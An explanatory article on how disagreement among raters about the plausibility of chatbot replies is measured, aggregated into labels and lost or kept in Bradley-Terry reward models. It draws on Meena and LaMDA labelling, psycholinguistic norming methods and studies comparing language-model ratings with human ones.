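# Disagreement about plausibility in reward data: how it is measured, combined and learned from

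## What is lost when several judgments become one label?

A language model is a program that learns to predict text. Companies that turn such models into chatbots train them further on human judgments. Most often, a person reads a prompt and two replies and records which reply is better. Researchers call these records preference data, and use the same term when people score each reply separately. A second model, the reward model, learns from the records to score any reply, and developers use those scores to train the language model.

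People often disagree about which reply is better, or about whether a reply makes sense at all. But training data usually keep only one judgment per item, so someone has to choose an aggregation rule, meaning any rule for reducing several judgments to one.

### From comparisons to a reward

Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Models of this type are pervasive in the later training of language models, according to *Steered Not Stirred* (2026). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, starts from the assumption that every reply has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability pA/(pA + pB). Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the reward, gives the usual form:

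P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB)))

The probability that the higher-reward option is preferred depends only on the gap between the two rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when the gap is 1, and 95% when the gap is 3. Adding 10 to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself.

To fit the reward model, developers compute, for each record, the probability that the formula gives to the reply the rater chose. They then adjust the model to minimize the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of that probability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, points out that this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. The text attributes the formula's appeal to its simple loss and warns that the formula does not capture every source of variation in preferences.

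In reinforcement learning, the language model generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring replies more probable. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. Its loss, which follows from the same Bradley-Terry formula, raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, compared with a frozen copy of the original model.

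Judgments now come from language models as well as humans. Lambert notes that a strong language model picks the preferred response in most of the popular datasets for DPO and similar methods.

### What plausibility is

Plausibility is how much sense a statement, event or reply makes to a reader, given what is known. Chatbot researchers tend to call it sensibleness.

A plausible reply can be false. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) describe a conversation in which one of them asked Google's chatbot about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne. The draft reply included the claim that she had helped to inspire Miró. Most readers would not question this, but Miró was active from 1918 to the late 1960s, and Gascoigne had her first solo exhibitions in the early 1970s. A true claim can also sound mistaken, for example that a day on Venus lasts longer than a Venusian year.

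Plausibility also differs from the probability that a language model assigns to a string of words. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which introduced Google's chatbot Meena, reports a search for the most probable replies to the question "Why do you like the ocean?" The top result was "Why don't you like the ocean?", with a length-adjusted log-probability of -1.70. "It's pretty and soothing", a far better answer, scored -17.19. Versions of Meena that predicted text better did tend to give replies that raters found sensible more often, and differences in prediction accounted for 93% of the variation in that rate. But Meena's replies were less sensible when it chose the most probable of 400 candidates than when it chose the most probable of 20.

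Whether a sentence is grammatical is also separate from whether it makes sense. "I like pizza, but I don't like it" is grammatical but contradicts itself. "Am not jon snow", the chatbot Cleverbot's reply to "You know nothing, Jon Snow!", has no subject but is labelled "sensible" in the Meena paper.

Plausibility comes in degrees, so a rater can express it as a graded judgment, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. If five raters all give a reply a 3, they agree that it is middling. A contested item, one to which different raters give clearly different judgments, can have the same average.

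### Two replies and five raters

Suppose five raters score two replies for plausibility from 1 to 5. Reply X gets 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1. Reply Y gets 3, 3, 4, 4 and 3. X is contested, since two raters find it perfectly sensible and one finds it senseless, while Y's scores differ by at most one point. Suppose a score of 4 or more counts as "sensible".

A hard label records one answer for each item, here the majority's, while a soft label records the share of raters who gave each answer, and those shares are used directly as the training target.

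| | Reply X | Reply Y |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5, 5, 4, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 4, 4, 3 |
| Hard label (majority) | sensible | not sensible |
| Mean | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Median | 4 | 3 |
| Soft label, yes or no | 60% sensible, 40% not | 40% sensible, 60% not |
| Soft label, all five points | 40% gave 5, 20% gave 4, 20% gave 2, 20% gave 1 | 40% gave 4, 60% gave 3 |

The means are identical, so a model that learns from means has the same target for a reply that divides its raters and for one that they all find middling. The hard label and the median do separate the two replies, in X's favour, but neither shows that the raters disagreed about X. X has the same hard label as a reply with five 5s. That label is also fragile, because it would have flipped if the third rater had given X a 3 instead of a 4. The same change would have lowered the median to 3 but the mean only to 3.2.

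The yes-or-no soft label makes Y look exactly as divided as X. Y's scores fall in a narrow band, but the cut at 4 runs through the middle of it, so a difference of one point becomes a disagreement. Of the summaries in the table, only the soft label over all five points shows which reply is contested, and it still omits who gave which score.

The missing names matter when the same people compare the replies. If the scores for both replies are listed in the same rater order, the first rater gave X a 5 and Y a 3. If each rater prefers the reply they scored higher, two prefer X, two prefer Y, and the third, who gave both a 4, has no preference. Many rating forms have an even number of options, so they don't allow ties. If the third rater arbitrarily picks X, X wins by three votes to two.

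When all five votes are in the training data, the Bradley-Terry loss for this pair is smallest where the formula gives 60%, at a reward gap of ln(3/2), or about 0.41. When only the majority's choice is in the data, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the gap widens, from 0.51 at a gap of 0.41 to 0.05 at a gap of 3. In practice, the gap does not grow indefinitely, because the model is also trained on other pairs and developers usually make only one pass over the data to avoid overfitting. But the single record still pushes X's reward up and Y's down just as a unanimous verdict would.

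The same step can also discard how strongly a rater preferred one reply. In early work at Anthropic, raters placed each pair of replies on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one to strongly preferring the other. Lambert reports that the reward model learned only from which side of the midpoint the rater had chosen.

### How Google collected "sensibleness" labels

For Meena, Adiwardana and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge, yes or no, whether a reply made sense in context. The workers were told to use common sense and to reject a reply if anything about it seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. LaMDA's raters later worked from nearly the same wording. The label therefore covers somewhat more than plausibility. Two raters following these instructions would have disagreed about the Miró reply if only one of them knew the dates of Gascoigne's career,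 because that rater would have had to reject it.

The main test used 1,477 short conversations, with five workers labelling each reply. Their agreement on sensibleness averaged 76%. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.42. The researchers say they used a majority vote of five for the turns of human speakers and of two rival chatbots, Mitsuku and XiaoIce. For the main test they report only the percentage of replies labelled sensible, so it is unclear how they settled three-to-two splits. They chose the question partly because pilot studies had shown that workers disagreed more on more subjective questions.

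Adiwardana and colleagues considered this level of agreement reasonable for a subjective question because their final results were always aggregates, such as the average over all of a chatbot's replies. That is a fair defence for a test, since one percentage for a whole chatbot can be useful even when there is considerable doubt about single replies. The defence is weaker when a model learns from each label, which is how Google used the labels two years later.

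Crowd workers held 6,400 conversations with the chatbot LaMDA, and five other workers marked each reply "yes", "no" or "maybe" for sensibleness. A reply counted as sensible if at least three of them marked it "yes". A "maybe" had the same effect as a "no", so a reply with two "yes" and three "maybe" answers got the same label as one that all five workers had marked "no". The instructions also told raters to choose "does not make sense" if in doubt, so uncertainty counted against a reply both when workers rated it and when the researchers tallied the votes.

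Withholding a "yes" on sensibleness also counted against the reply's other labels. The rater was automatically counted as a "no" on whether the reply was specific to the conversation, a label that also required three votes. With two raters already counted as "no", Reply X would have needed every remaining vote to be labelled specific.

Thoppilan and colleagues then trained LaMDA to predict these labels, coded as 1 or 0. In conversation, the system generated several candidate replies, dropped those it predicted to be unsafe, and ranked the rest by predicted quality, with sensibleness given three times the weight of either specificity or interestingness. The researchers also used the quality and safety predictions to filter 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue down to 800,000, then trained the model again on those. A three-to-two vote could therefore influence both which reply a user saw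 and which dialogue the model was trained on.

Under the same three-of-five rule, 92.3% of LaMDA's replies counted as sensible, whether three workers or all five judged them so. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine patterns of disagreement between the workers, and they propose that later work account for systematic disagreements rooted in social and cultural norms. Outside Google, *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models* (2022) also used a vote of five on each turn, with Meena's definition of sensibleness.

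### Error or information

These rules may have discarded something worth keeping, depending on why the raters disagreed. On one view, the error view, every item has a true label, and raters who chose a different one were tired, careless or confused by the instructions. On another, the information view, raters can disagree because the item really does strike people differently, and their disagreement is then a fact about the item that a model could learn.

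Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, think that whether to treat disagreement as error depends on the task. Counting how often a name occurs in a document has one correct answer, so a count that differs from it is an error. Guidelines can settle most of what matters in labelling images, though some pictures stay ambiguous. Recognising sexist or political language draws on a rater's own background and beliefs, so they would keep the disagreement in those tasks. They add that raters also make plain mistakes on subjective tasks, so keeping every label is not a solution.

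Their examples come from toxicity, religion and summarising, and plausibility doesn't fit at any single point on their scale. Whether a reply contradicts itself can be checked almost as objectively as its word count. In one of Meena's conversations, a user said a predatory bird was loose in an office and about to eat the chatbot, and Meena answered that it would call 911. Whether that answer makes sense depends much more on the reader.

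Labels can hide important differences even when coders agree closely. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers whose rules for coding violence on television were so strict that their coders agreed closely, but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

The Bradley-Terry model is closer to the view that disagreement is error, since it treats observed preferences as a noisy reflection of one underlying strength per reply. Not all of its users have settled on that view, and Lambert lists whether to treat disagreement as noise or signal among the open questions about preference data.

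The effect of a majority vote depends on why raters disagree. Suppose each rater independently has an 80% chance of calling a reply sensible. A majority of five will then call it sensible 94% of the time. If the reply is sensible and the other 20% of judgments are mistakes, the vote raises accuracy from 80% to 94%. But if one reader in five truly finds the reply senseless, the vote understates that minority, because its view becomes the label only 6% of the time.

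## How is plausibility measured?

One vote per reply cannot show whether a dissenting rater was careless or really found the reply senseless. Psycholinguists, who study how people understand and produce language, collect such judgments more carefully. They have many people rate the test sentences before using them in an experiment, a step called norming or pretesting.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024), in *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, explain why researchers collect plausibility ratings before running an experiment. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people read more slowly when a sentence mentions two people, as in "The photographer that the manager sent was helpful", than when it mentions a person and a thing, as in "The contract that the manager sent was helpful". If sending a photographer seems odder than sending a contract, the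 oddness alone could slow readers down. So the researcher first has other people rate "the manager sent the photographer" and "the manager sent the contract", and keeps the pair only if the ratings are close. Other experiments only require the mean rating to meet a cut-off, such as at least 5 out of 7 for sentences meant to be plausible, or at most 3 for sentences meant to be implausible.

### A norming study step by step

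Researchers start by writing each item in matched versions that differ only in the feature they want to compare. One set that Amouyal and colleagues used pairs "The knife had been recently sharpened" with "The shirt had been recently sharpened". Careful designs also balance who does what. In *ChatGPT-simulated sentence plausibility in event contexts, with teens, younger and older adults* (Knoeferle, 2026), a ballerina splashes a cellist in one sentence and a cellist splashes a ballerina in another, so a feeling that ballerinas don't splash people cannot favour one type of sentence.

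A rater who saw both the knife and the shirt would judge one against the other, so researchers split the versions across lists in an arrangement called a Latin square. With 40 items in two versions, the first list has version A of items 1 to 20 and version B of items 21 to 40, and the second list has the reverse. Each rater gets one list, and so sees every item once and both versions equally often. The researchers then add fillers, unrelated sentences of varied structure that make it harder to guess what the study compares.

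The instructions have to say what the raters are judging. In *Quantifying sentence acceptability measures*, Langsford, Perfors and colleagues (2018) collected ratings of acceptability, meaning how natural and well formed a sentence sounds. Before starting, participants had to pick the definition of acceptability from four options. One of the wrong ones was how likely the sentence is to be true. Anyone who chose wrongly went back to the instructions. Meena's question was broader, so two raters could reject a reply for unrelated reasons.

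Scale anchors are the labels that give the points on a rating scale their meaning. Langsford and colleagues (2018) used five unnumbered buttons with "Bad" at one end and "Good" at the other, while Knoeferle's scale ran from 1 for "very implausible" to 7 for "very plausible". Participants are also given practice items when a task is unfamiliar. In the 2018 study, those who rated acceptability with any number they chose first practised estimating the lengths of lines, with feedback, until their estimates were close enough.

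Attention checks are items with an obvious answer. Langsford and colleagues excluded anyone who preferred "Eva was killed from John" to "Eva was killed by John", or who failed a similar check, and they decided on these exclusions before any other analysis. Over four rounds of recruitment, 60 of 611 people failed at least one check. If a tenth of all raters are inattentive, 41% of randomly drawn panels of five will include at least one inattentive rater.

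The four datasets in the study by Amouyal and colleagues had 10, about 20, 30 and 40 ratings per sentence. Langsford and colleagues found that average scores came close to their maximum reliability at about 13 ratings per sentence, but detecting a minority view takes more raters. If 30% of readers find a reply senseless, a panel of five has a 17% chance of including none of them, compared with less than 0.1% for a panel of 20.

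### Ratings, choices and free numbers

Langsford and colleagues compared response formats using the same 300 sentences, in 150 matched pairs taken from examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. On the rating scale, people clicked one of five buttons. In magnitude estimation, they gave each sentence any positive number, relative to a reference sentence set at 100. In the choice tasks, they picked the more acceptable of two sentences or called them equal, so the choice was not strictly forced. Some people compared the sentences within matched pairs, and others compared sentences paired at random.

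The researchers scored the sentences in the random pairs in two ways. One score was the share of comparisons that a sentence won. The other came from a Thurstone model, which is similar to the Bradley-Terry model but uses a normal curve instead of a logistic one. It places all the sentences on one scale, taking into account which sentences each one was compared with.

For each pair of tasks, 135 people did everything twice in one sitting, with a spot-the-difference puzzle in between. A new group of similar size did everything once. The counts in the table are out of 150 matched pairs of sentences. The verdict on a pair "changed" if the difference between its two sentences was statistically significant in one round but not the other.

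| Format | Changed, same people | Changed, new people | No significant difference in first round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | 11 | 17 | 24 |
| Choice, matched pairs | 13 | 15 | 11 |
| Choice, random pairs, Thurstone model | 12 | 18 | 31 |
| Choice, random pairs, share of wins | 26 | 27 | 49 |
| Magnitude estimation, standardised | 15 | 21 | 35 |
| Magnitude estimation, not standardised | 18 | 28 | 44 |

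The differences in changed verdicts could be due to chance, but the correlations between rounds ranked the formats in much the same order. Choices within matched pairs were the most reliable, and the rating scale was the most reliable of the formats that put all sentences on one scale. Magnitude estimation gave raters the most freedom, and much of the extra variation came from differences in how people use numbers. Since the retest came within about half an hour, people may have remembered some answers, which would make every format look more reliable than it is. The comparison with new people avoids this problem, and the rating scale did well there too.

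A slider lets raters mark any point along a line. It has fixed ends, like a rating scale, but allows fine distinctions, like magnitude estimation. Langsford and colleagues did not test sliders. Their results give some reason to doubt that the extra precision would add much information, though only a direct test could settle the question.

Choice within matched pairs most resembles preference data. It detected the most differences, but it was also the only format where a significant preference sometimes reversed when the researchers analysed smaller samples. Its results also favoured the sentence that linguists had judged worse in 14 of the 150 pairs, while no other format's did so in more than two. Langsford and colleagues think most of these were real but tiny effects that only this format could detect. But in some cases, seeing the sentences together may have changed people's judgment.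 People preferred "There are leaves green" to "There are leaves burnt", perhaps because the comparison drew their attention to the two words that differed, and "green" goes with "leaves". When they judged the sentences separately, they favoured "burnt". Showing two chatbot replies side by side could have similar effects.

### What standardising removes

Some raters use the whole scale and others stay near the top. To remove such differences, researchers often standardise scores by subtracting each rater's mean and dividing by that rater's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread.

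Suppose Rater A gives three replies 5, 3 and 1, and Rater B gives them 5, 4 and 3. Standardising turns both sets into 1.22, 0 and -1.22. If A and B see the replies in the same way and only use the scale differently, this removes an irrelevant difference. In the 2018 study, standardising magnitude estimates cut the number of changed verdicts from 28 to 21 when new people did the task, but only from 18 to 15 when the same people repeated it. If standardising mainly removes differences between people, it should help more with new people, as it did here.

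But B may really have found the weakest reply passable, in which case standardising erases a difference of opinion. The loss can be serious when a rater dislikes everything. If Rater C gives the three replies 1, 1 and 2, the standardised scores are -0.71, -0.71 and 1.41. C's "2" then counts for more than A's "5", although C thought the reply made little sense. A rater who gives every reply the same score has a standard deviation of zero, so their scores cannot be standardised.

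The procedure also assumes that raters saw comparable items. If one rater got the worst replies, their mean is low partly because of the replies, and subtracting it makes those replies look better than they are. Balanced lists prevent this, which is another reason to use them.

### A hidden scale with thresholds

Standardising ratings still assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, but the points on a rating scale are only guaranteed to be in order. Taylor, Rousselet and colleagues (2022), in *Rating norms should be calculated from cumulative link mixed effects models*, recommend a model that doesn't make this assumption.

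The cumulative-link mixed model supposes that each judgment starts as a position on a continuous hidden scale, here a scale of plausibility. That position is the sum of three parts: a value for the item, a shift for the rater, who may be lenient or strict, and random noise. Thresholds cut the hidden scale into stretches, one for each point on the rating scale, and the rater reports the stretch in which the judgment falls. If the noise follows a normal curve, the probability of a rating of k or lower is

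P(rating ≤ k) = Φ((t_k - item - rater)/s)

Here t_k is the threshold between k and k + 1, s is the spread of the noise, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The software estimates the thresholds, item values and rater shifts together from all the ratings.

For example, a five-point scale might have thresholds at -0.6, -0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and judgments with a spread of 1. If an item has a hidden value of 1, an average rater gives it a 5 whenever the judgment lands above 0.6, which happens 66% of the time. A lenient rater with a shift of 0.5 gives it a 5 in 82% of cases, and a strict rater with a shift of -0.5 does so in 46%. The three raters differ only in leniency, and the model can attribute the difference to them rather than to the item if each has rated enough other items.

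Real thresholds can be uneven. Taylor and colleagues applied the model to about 81,000 ratings, by 677 people, of how similar two letters look on a seven-point scale. The stretch for a rating of 4 was 0.55 wide, and the stretch for a 6 was 1.46. Across repeated random splits of the data into halves, the model's item values agreed better between halves than raw means did, except at the bottom of the scale, where every rater had given some pairs, such as "o" and "j", a 1. The raw mean for such a pair looks perfectly precise, but the ratings can't show how far below the lowest threshold the pair lies. The model's estimate includes that uncertainty. Taylor and colleagues suggest wording the instructions or anchors so that fewer items pile up at the ends.

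Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology*, a tutorial, warns that treating ranks as distances can distort effect sizes and raise error rates. *Using Mixed Effect Models to Analyze Acceptability Rating* argues that, for ratings of this kind, simpler models work well even when their assumptions are false. The 2018 comparison gives the second view some support, because standardised ratings correlated at 0.95 with Thurstone scores, which do not rely on a rating scale. Taylor and colleagues also accept that raw means usually order items well enough. The problem lies in the distances between items, which matter to a Bradley-Terry reward model.

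### Why middling means have the widest spread

In many sets of ratings, items with means near either end of the scale have small standard deviations, and items with means in the middle have large ones. Pollock argued in 2018 that averages in the middle mostly reflect split opinion. If half the raters give a word 1 and half give it 5, the mean is 3 even though nobody chose 3.

Part of the pattern results from the scale having a minimum and maximum. On a scale from 1 to 5, an item with mean m cannot have a standard deviation above the square root of (5 - m)(m - 1). This limit is 2 for a mean of 3 but only 0.87 for a mean of 4.8, because ratings can't vary much when most of them are 5s. An item with a mean of 3 can still have a standard deviation of zero if every rater gives it a 3.

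Uneven thresholds can add to the effect. The next table applies the formula to three items at hidden values of 0, 1 and 2, each with a spread of 1. The evenly spaced thresholds are at -1.5, -0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The uneven thresholds are the ones from the earlier example, which leave only narrow ranges for the ratings 2, 3 and 4.

| Hidden value | Even thresholds: mean | Even: standard deviation | Narrow middle: mean | Narrow middle: standard deviation |
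|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.01 | 3.00 | 1.58 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 0.92 | 4.27 | 1.19 |
| 2 | 4.62 | 0.63 | 4.86 | 0.52 |

People disagree equally about all three items by construction, but the standard deviation of their ratings falls from 1.01 to 0.63 across the items when the thresholds are evenly spaced, only because the scale has an end. When the thresholds are close together in the middle, it falls from 1.58 to 0.52. The item at 0 then looks badly split, with 27% of ratings at 1, 27% at 5 and only 16% at 3, although the hidden judgments form a single hump around the middle. The means are also distorted, with two equal steps on the hidden scale becoming steps of 1.27 and 0.59.

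In the letter ratings, the hump in the middle disappeared once Taylor and colleagues estimated the hidden means and spreads. In a later conference talk, *How to (Better) Norm Word Ratings*, Taylor lists sentence plausibility among the qualities researchers measure with such scales, and attributes much of the apparent mid-scale disagreement to treating ranks as distances. A memory experiment by Neath and Surprenant also counts against Pollock. They found that average ratings of concreteness (how directly the senses can experience what a word refers to) predicted recall equally well whether or not raters had disagreed about the words.

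Still, some of the spread reflects real disagreement. When people rated words from very masculine to very feminine on a seven-point scale, "bridegroom" and "name" both averaged about 4. Raters agreed that "name" was neutral, but "bridegroom", which refers to a man and contains the word "bride", drew ratings towards both ends. In *Investigating the Nature of Disagreements on Mid-Scale Ratings*, Knupleš, Frassinelli and Schulte im Walde (2023) took mid-scale words from a large collection of concreteness ratings, with 25 raters per word, and grouped them by their individual ratings. They found several systematic patterns of disagreement, and advise researchers to filter out such words or make finer distinctions among them.

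Comparing items with the same mean is therefore a useful check. Replies X and Y, from the five-rater example, have the same mean, but their standard deviations are 1.62 and 0.49. An effect that depends only on the mean cannot explain this difference, though five ratings per reply is a small sample.

The mixed model can estimate a separate spread for each item, but it does not by itself show whether readers fall into two camps. It usually assumes that the judgments of each item have a single peak, so a reply that half of readers find sensible and half find senseless would get a middling value and a wide spread. Taylor and colleagues showed in simulations that the model still recovers item averages better than raw means do when the hidden judgments have two peaks, but this helps only someone who wants the average.

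### Can language models stand in for the raters?

Collecting plausibility ratings from people, known as norming, is slow and expensive, so Amouyal and colleagues tested whether the language models of 2023 could do it. They asked each model for 20 ratings per sentence on a scale from 1 to 7. When the prompt included example ratings suited to each dataset, GPT-4's average ratings correlated with human averages at 0.78 to 0.92. Ratings from two halves of the human raters correlated with each other at 0.87 to 0.94, which is a rough ceiling for any model.

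That was good enough for coarse filtering. On two of the three datasets tested, a cut-off on GPT-4's ratings kept most of the plausible sentences and very few implausible ones. On the third, which included the sharpened shirt, the researchers had to discard about half the sentences for 80% to 90% of the rest to be plausible by human standards.

Matching pairs of sentences by plausibility went much worse. The researchers used GPT-3.5's ratings to predict which of 40 pairs people would find equally plausible. They chose GPT-3.5 because its ratings correlated best with the human averages on this dataset, at 0.79. Its best F1 score, which combines the share of accepted pairs that were right with the share of right pairs that were accepted, was 0.55 out of 1. The differences between its ratings within each pair correlated with the human differences at only 0.31. A model can therefore rank a varied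 set of sentences well and still be poor at judging the small differences that matter when two replies are both reasonable.

The models' ratings also varied far less than people's, even at a sampling temperature of 1.5, a setting that makes the output more random. Amouyal and colleagues suggest that a model trained on text by many authors may give something like an average of many people's ratings each time. If so, asking it 20 times would give 20 estimates of that average, from which we could learn little about how readers differ.

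Knoeferle's study, published in March 2026, used newer versions of ChatGPT to simulate people of different ages, 200 at a time. In a preliminary check, 19 of 20 simple sentences got the same rating on every run. The simulated participants in her pilot studies differed little beyond their age groups, so she asked ChatGPT to generate the ratings again with more variation between people. The spread in those ratings therefore partly reflects her request and can't be used to measure human disagreement.

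Knoeferle also compared ChatGPT 5.2 with existing human ratings. The model always rated plausible sentences above implausible ones, but the size of the gap depended on the prompt and the set of items. On 88 items, the gap was 4.39 points in the human ratings and 1.3 to 3.1 in the simulations. On the full dataset, the human gap was 3.49, while the model's was 3.08 to 4.30 with one prompt wording and 1.68 to 2.41 with another. Ratings from separate chats came closer to human variability than ratings from several simulations in one chat, but they still varied less than human ratings.

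Knoeferle's prompts for the main simulations included a numeric code for each sentence's condition, which human raters would not see, and she used no filler sentences. Both choices may have made the differences between conditions clearer than they would be with people. The age effects are even harder to interpret. When given a short description of the event, simulated people aged 55 to 65 rated unusual events 2.58 on average in English and 6.47 in German. There are no human ratings of the same materials by age group to compare these with, and Knoeferle offers the results as hypotheses to test on people.

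### What reward-data collection leaves out

Developers who collect preference data usually skip much of this routine. They seldom write matched versions, so two replies from a chatbot may differ in length, tone and accuracy as well as plausibility, and a rater's choice does not show which difference decided it. Raters see the replies side by side, and often only one person judges each pair.

There are practical reasons for this. Forty ratings for each of 50 sentences make 2,000 judgments. The same budget could cover 2,000 different pairs of replies, which may teach a reward model more about the range of things people ask. Comparisons also avoid the problem of lenient raters, which norming has to correct, because a rater who is lenient towards both replies can still say which is better. Leniency matters when people judge replies one at a time, as LaMDA's raters did, because three strict raters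 on a panel of five could fail a reply that most other panels would have passed.

Rater identifiers take little effort to keep. If a dataset is released without them, researchers can't standardise each rater's scores or include a rater term in a mixed model, however many people judged each reply.

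## What does disagreement about plausibility look like?

Five ratings can show that people disagree about a reply, but statistical tests on so few ratings can't reliably distinguish one broad group of raters from two opposed groups. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) makes this point in a study of offensive comments and proposes a simpler measure, an opposition index that divides the scale into low, middle and high. The index is 1 when half the raters choose the low end and half the high end, and 0 when the ratings do not include both ends. In the five-rater example, Reply Y would score 0 and Reply X would score high.

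To see the whole shape of the disagreement, other researchers have collected between 25 and 100 judgments per item.

### Inferences with a single peak

For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) adapted COPA, an older test of choosing the more plausible of two outcomes for a given situation. They separated the outcomes so that people would judge each one alone. For example, "A drought occurred in the region" appears once with "The crops perished" and once with "The water became contaminated". Splitting 105 questions this way gave them 210 inferences, a dataset they call ProbCOPA.

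People rated how likely each outcome was on a slider from 0 to 100. A guide labeled the numbers in words, such as "likely" for 66 to 84 and "totally even chance" for 50. Everyone first did five practice examples with feedback, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed more than one of five attention checks. That left 25 to 30 ratings per inference.

When 30 new people rated 30 of the inferences, their average ratings put the inferences in almost the same order as the original averages had, with a correlation of 0.98. For a third group, who saw slightly different wording, the correlation was 0.97. The researchers also found no significant differences in the spread of ratings, but with about 30 ratings on each side of each comparison, they could have detected only large differences.

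The ratings had three peaks when pooled over the whole dataset, one near each end of the scale and one in the middle, but the ratings for a single inference almost always had only one. Kamath and colleagues checked this with Silverman's test, which measures how much smoothing a distribution needs before only one peak remains. No inference showed significant evidence of a second peak. But the test seems cautious, since at the usual 5% level chance alone should have produced about ten false positives among 210 inferences. It could have missed small minorities, because if one reader in ten understood an inference differently from the rest, only about three of its 28 ratings would show it.

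A standard deviation alone would not have separated the two cases. If half of all readers rate an outcome at about 30 and half at about 70, with a standard deviation of 10 within each half, the overall mean is 50 and the standard deviation is 22. A single broad hump around 50 can have the same mean and standard deviation, but about 18% of its ratings would fall between 45 and 55, compared with 6% for the divided readers. Partly for this reason, Kamath and colleagues measured spread by differential entropy, which depends on how much of the scale the ratings cover rather than on their distance from the mean.

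By this measure, people agreed most about outcomes they found very likely or very unlikely, and least about those in the middle. The limits of the scale explain part of that pattern, as they do for other ratings. They don't explain why no inference in the dataset has ratings clustered near the middle, since 28 people could all have answered close to 50. Perhaps readers have to assume more details when they judge middling outcomes. For example, whether a drought contaminates the water depends on the region, which each reader has to imagine.

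People also took longer on the inferences they disagreed about. Kamath and colleagues take this as evidence that the disagreement comes from difficulty rather than noise. Careless raters would probably have answered faster, which supports this interpretation, but the correlation between response time and disagreement was only 0.31.

### Eight language models on the same inferences

Kamath and colleagues then gave ProbCOPA to eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reasoning models are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. All eight date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. Each model received the same guide to the scale and rated every inference 30 times.

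The models agreed with people about outcomes at either end of the scale but not about those in between, because they rarely gave ratings near the middle. GPT-5 gave such ratings more often than the other models. The new group of people gave medians close to the original ones across the whole scale, so disagreement about the middling outcomes was not inevitable.

The models' ratings also varied too little. Gemini 3 varied less than people did on every one of the 210 inferences, and the other models almost never varied more. On a sample of 30 inferences, the researchers tried several remedies:

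- Raising the sampling temperature often led to endless strings of random text before the ratings varied as much as people's.
- Prompting the models to answer as people with different backgrounds or personalities had little effect.
- Making the models reason for longer did not significantly change the median rating of any inference.

Pooling all the models' answers brought them closer to the human ratings, but ratings from a new group of people were still much closer. The researchers also tried Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, but left it out of the main comparison because it usually gave the same number all 30 times, apparently without reasoning first.

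The models' written reasoning did reflect human disagreement. Gemini 3 wrote more about inferences that divided people, with a correlation of 0.50, and 90 of the 100 reasoning texts that the researchers read considered alternative outcomes. For "The girl looked pale", followed by "Her father read her a story", DeepSeek-R1 mentioned that the father might instead give her medicine or take her to a doctor. But the models' final numbers still did not vary as people's do. If developers use models like these to label training data, the labels will overstate certainty most for the items that people disagree about most.

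### Items with two peaks

*Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019), an earlier study, found that ratings do sometimes form two groups. It used 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets for natural language inference, a task in which people read one sentence, the premise, and judge whether another, the hypothesis, follows from it, contradicts it or does neither. This overlaps with judging plausibility but differs from it, because a hypothesis can be very plausible without following from the premise.

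Fifty people rated each pair on a slider. After the researchers removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. The researchers fitted each pair's ratings with a single normal curve and with a mixture of as many curves as the data seemed to support. They then compared how well the two predicted ten ratings per pair that they had set aside, because a mixture could look better just by fitting random variation in one sample.

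One curve was enough for most pairs, but in 20% of pairs a second curve accounted for more than a fifth of the ratings. The mixtures generally predicted the held-out ratings at least as well as single curves did. In some of the split pairs, raters disagreed about what a word meant, such as whether swatting is necessarily forceful or whether a person who "confesses that" something happened must be telling the truth.

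Kamath and colleagues suggest that they found no such splits because of their choice of items. Their sentences are short and describe everyday events, while some of the 2019 pairs came from datasets designed to test fine points of meaning. This explanation is reasonable, but two differences in method may also have contributed.

The middle of the scale meant an even chance in ProbCOPA, but in the 2019 instructions it meant that the premise does not settle whether the hypothesis is true. Under those instructions, a rater who thought a hypothesis likely but not certain could reasonably choose the middle or a point well to the right. Two people with the same belief could then end up in different groups.

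The statistical tests differed too. When ratings pile up at one end of a slider, their distribution is lopsided, and two normal curves can fit it better than one, even on new data. A better fit with two curves therefore doesn't always mean that there are two camps. Silverman's test does not assume a normal curve, though it may miss small groups.

Even if the items explain most of the difference, only test writers can avoid ambiguous sentences. Chatbot users and chatbots produce them all the time.

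### A hundred labels per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 labels for each of the 4,645 items in ChaosNLI, the dataset they introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* Five raters had originally split three to two on each of the 3,113 items that came from two standard inference datasets. These items were chosen for that disagreement, so they can't show how common it is.

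The other 1,532 items are the full development set of a task closer to plausibility. Each item gives the beginning and end of a very short story, and people choose which of two events is more likely to connect them. People tended to either agree strongly on an item or split fairly evenly.

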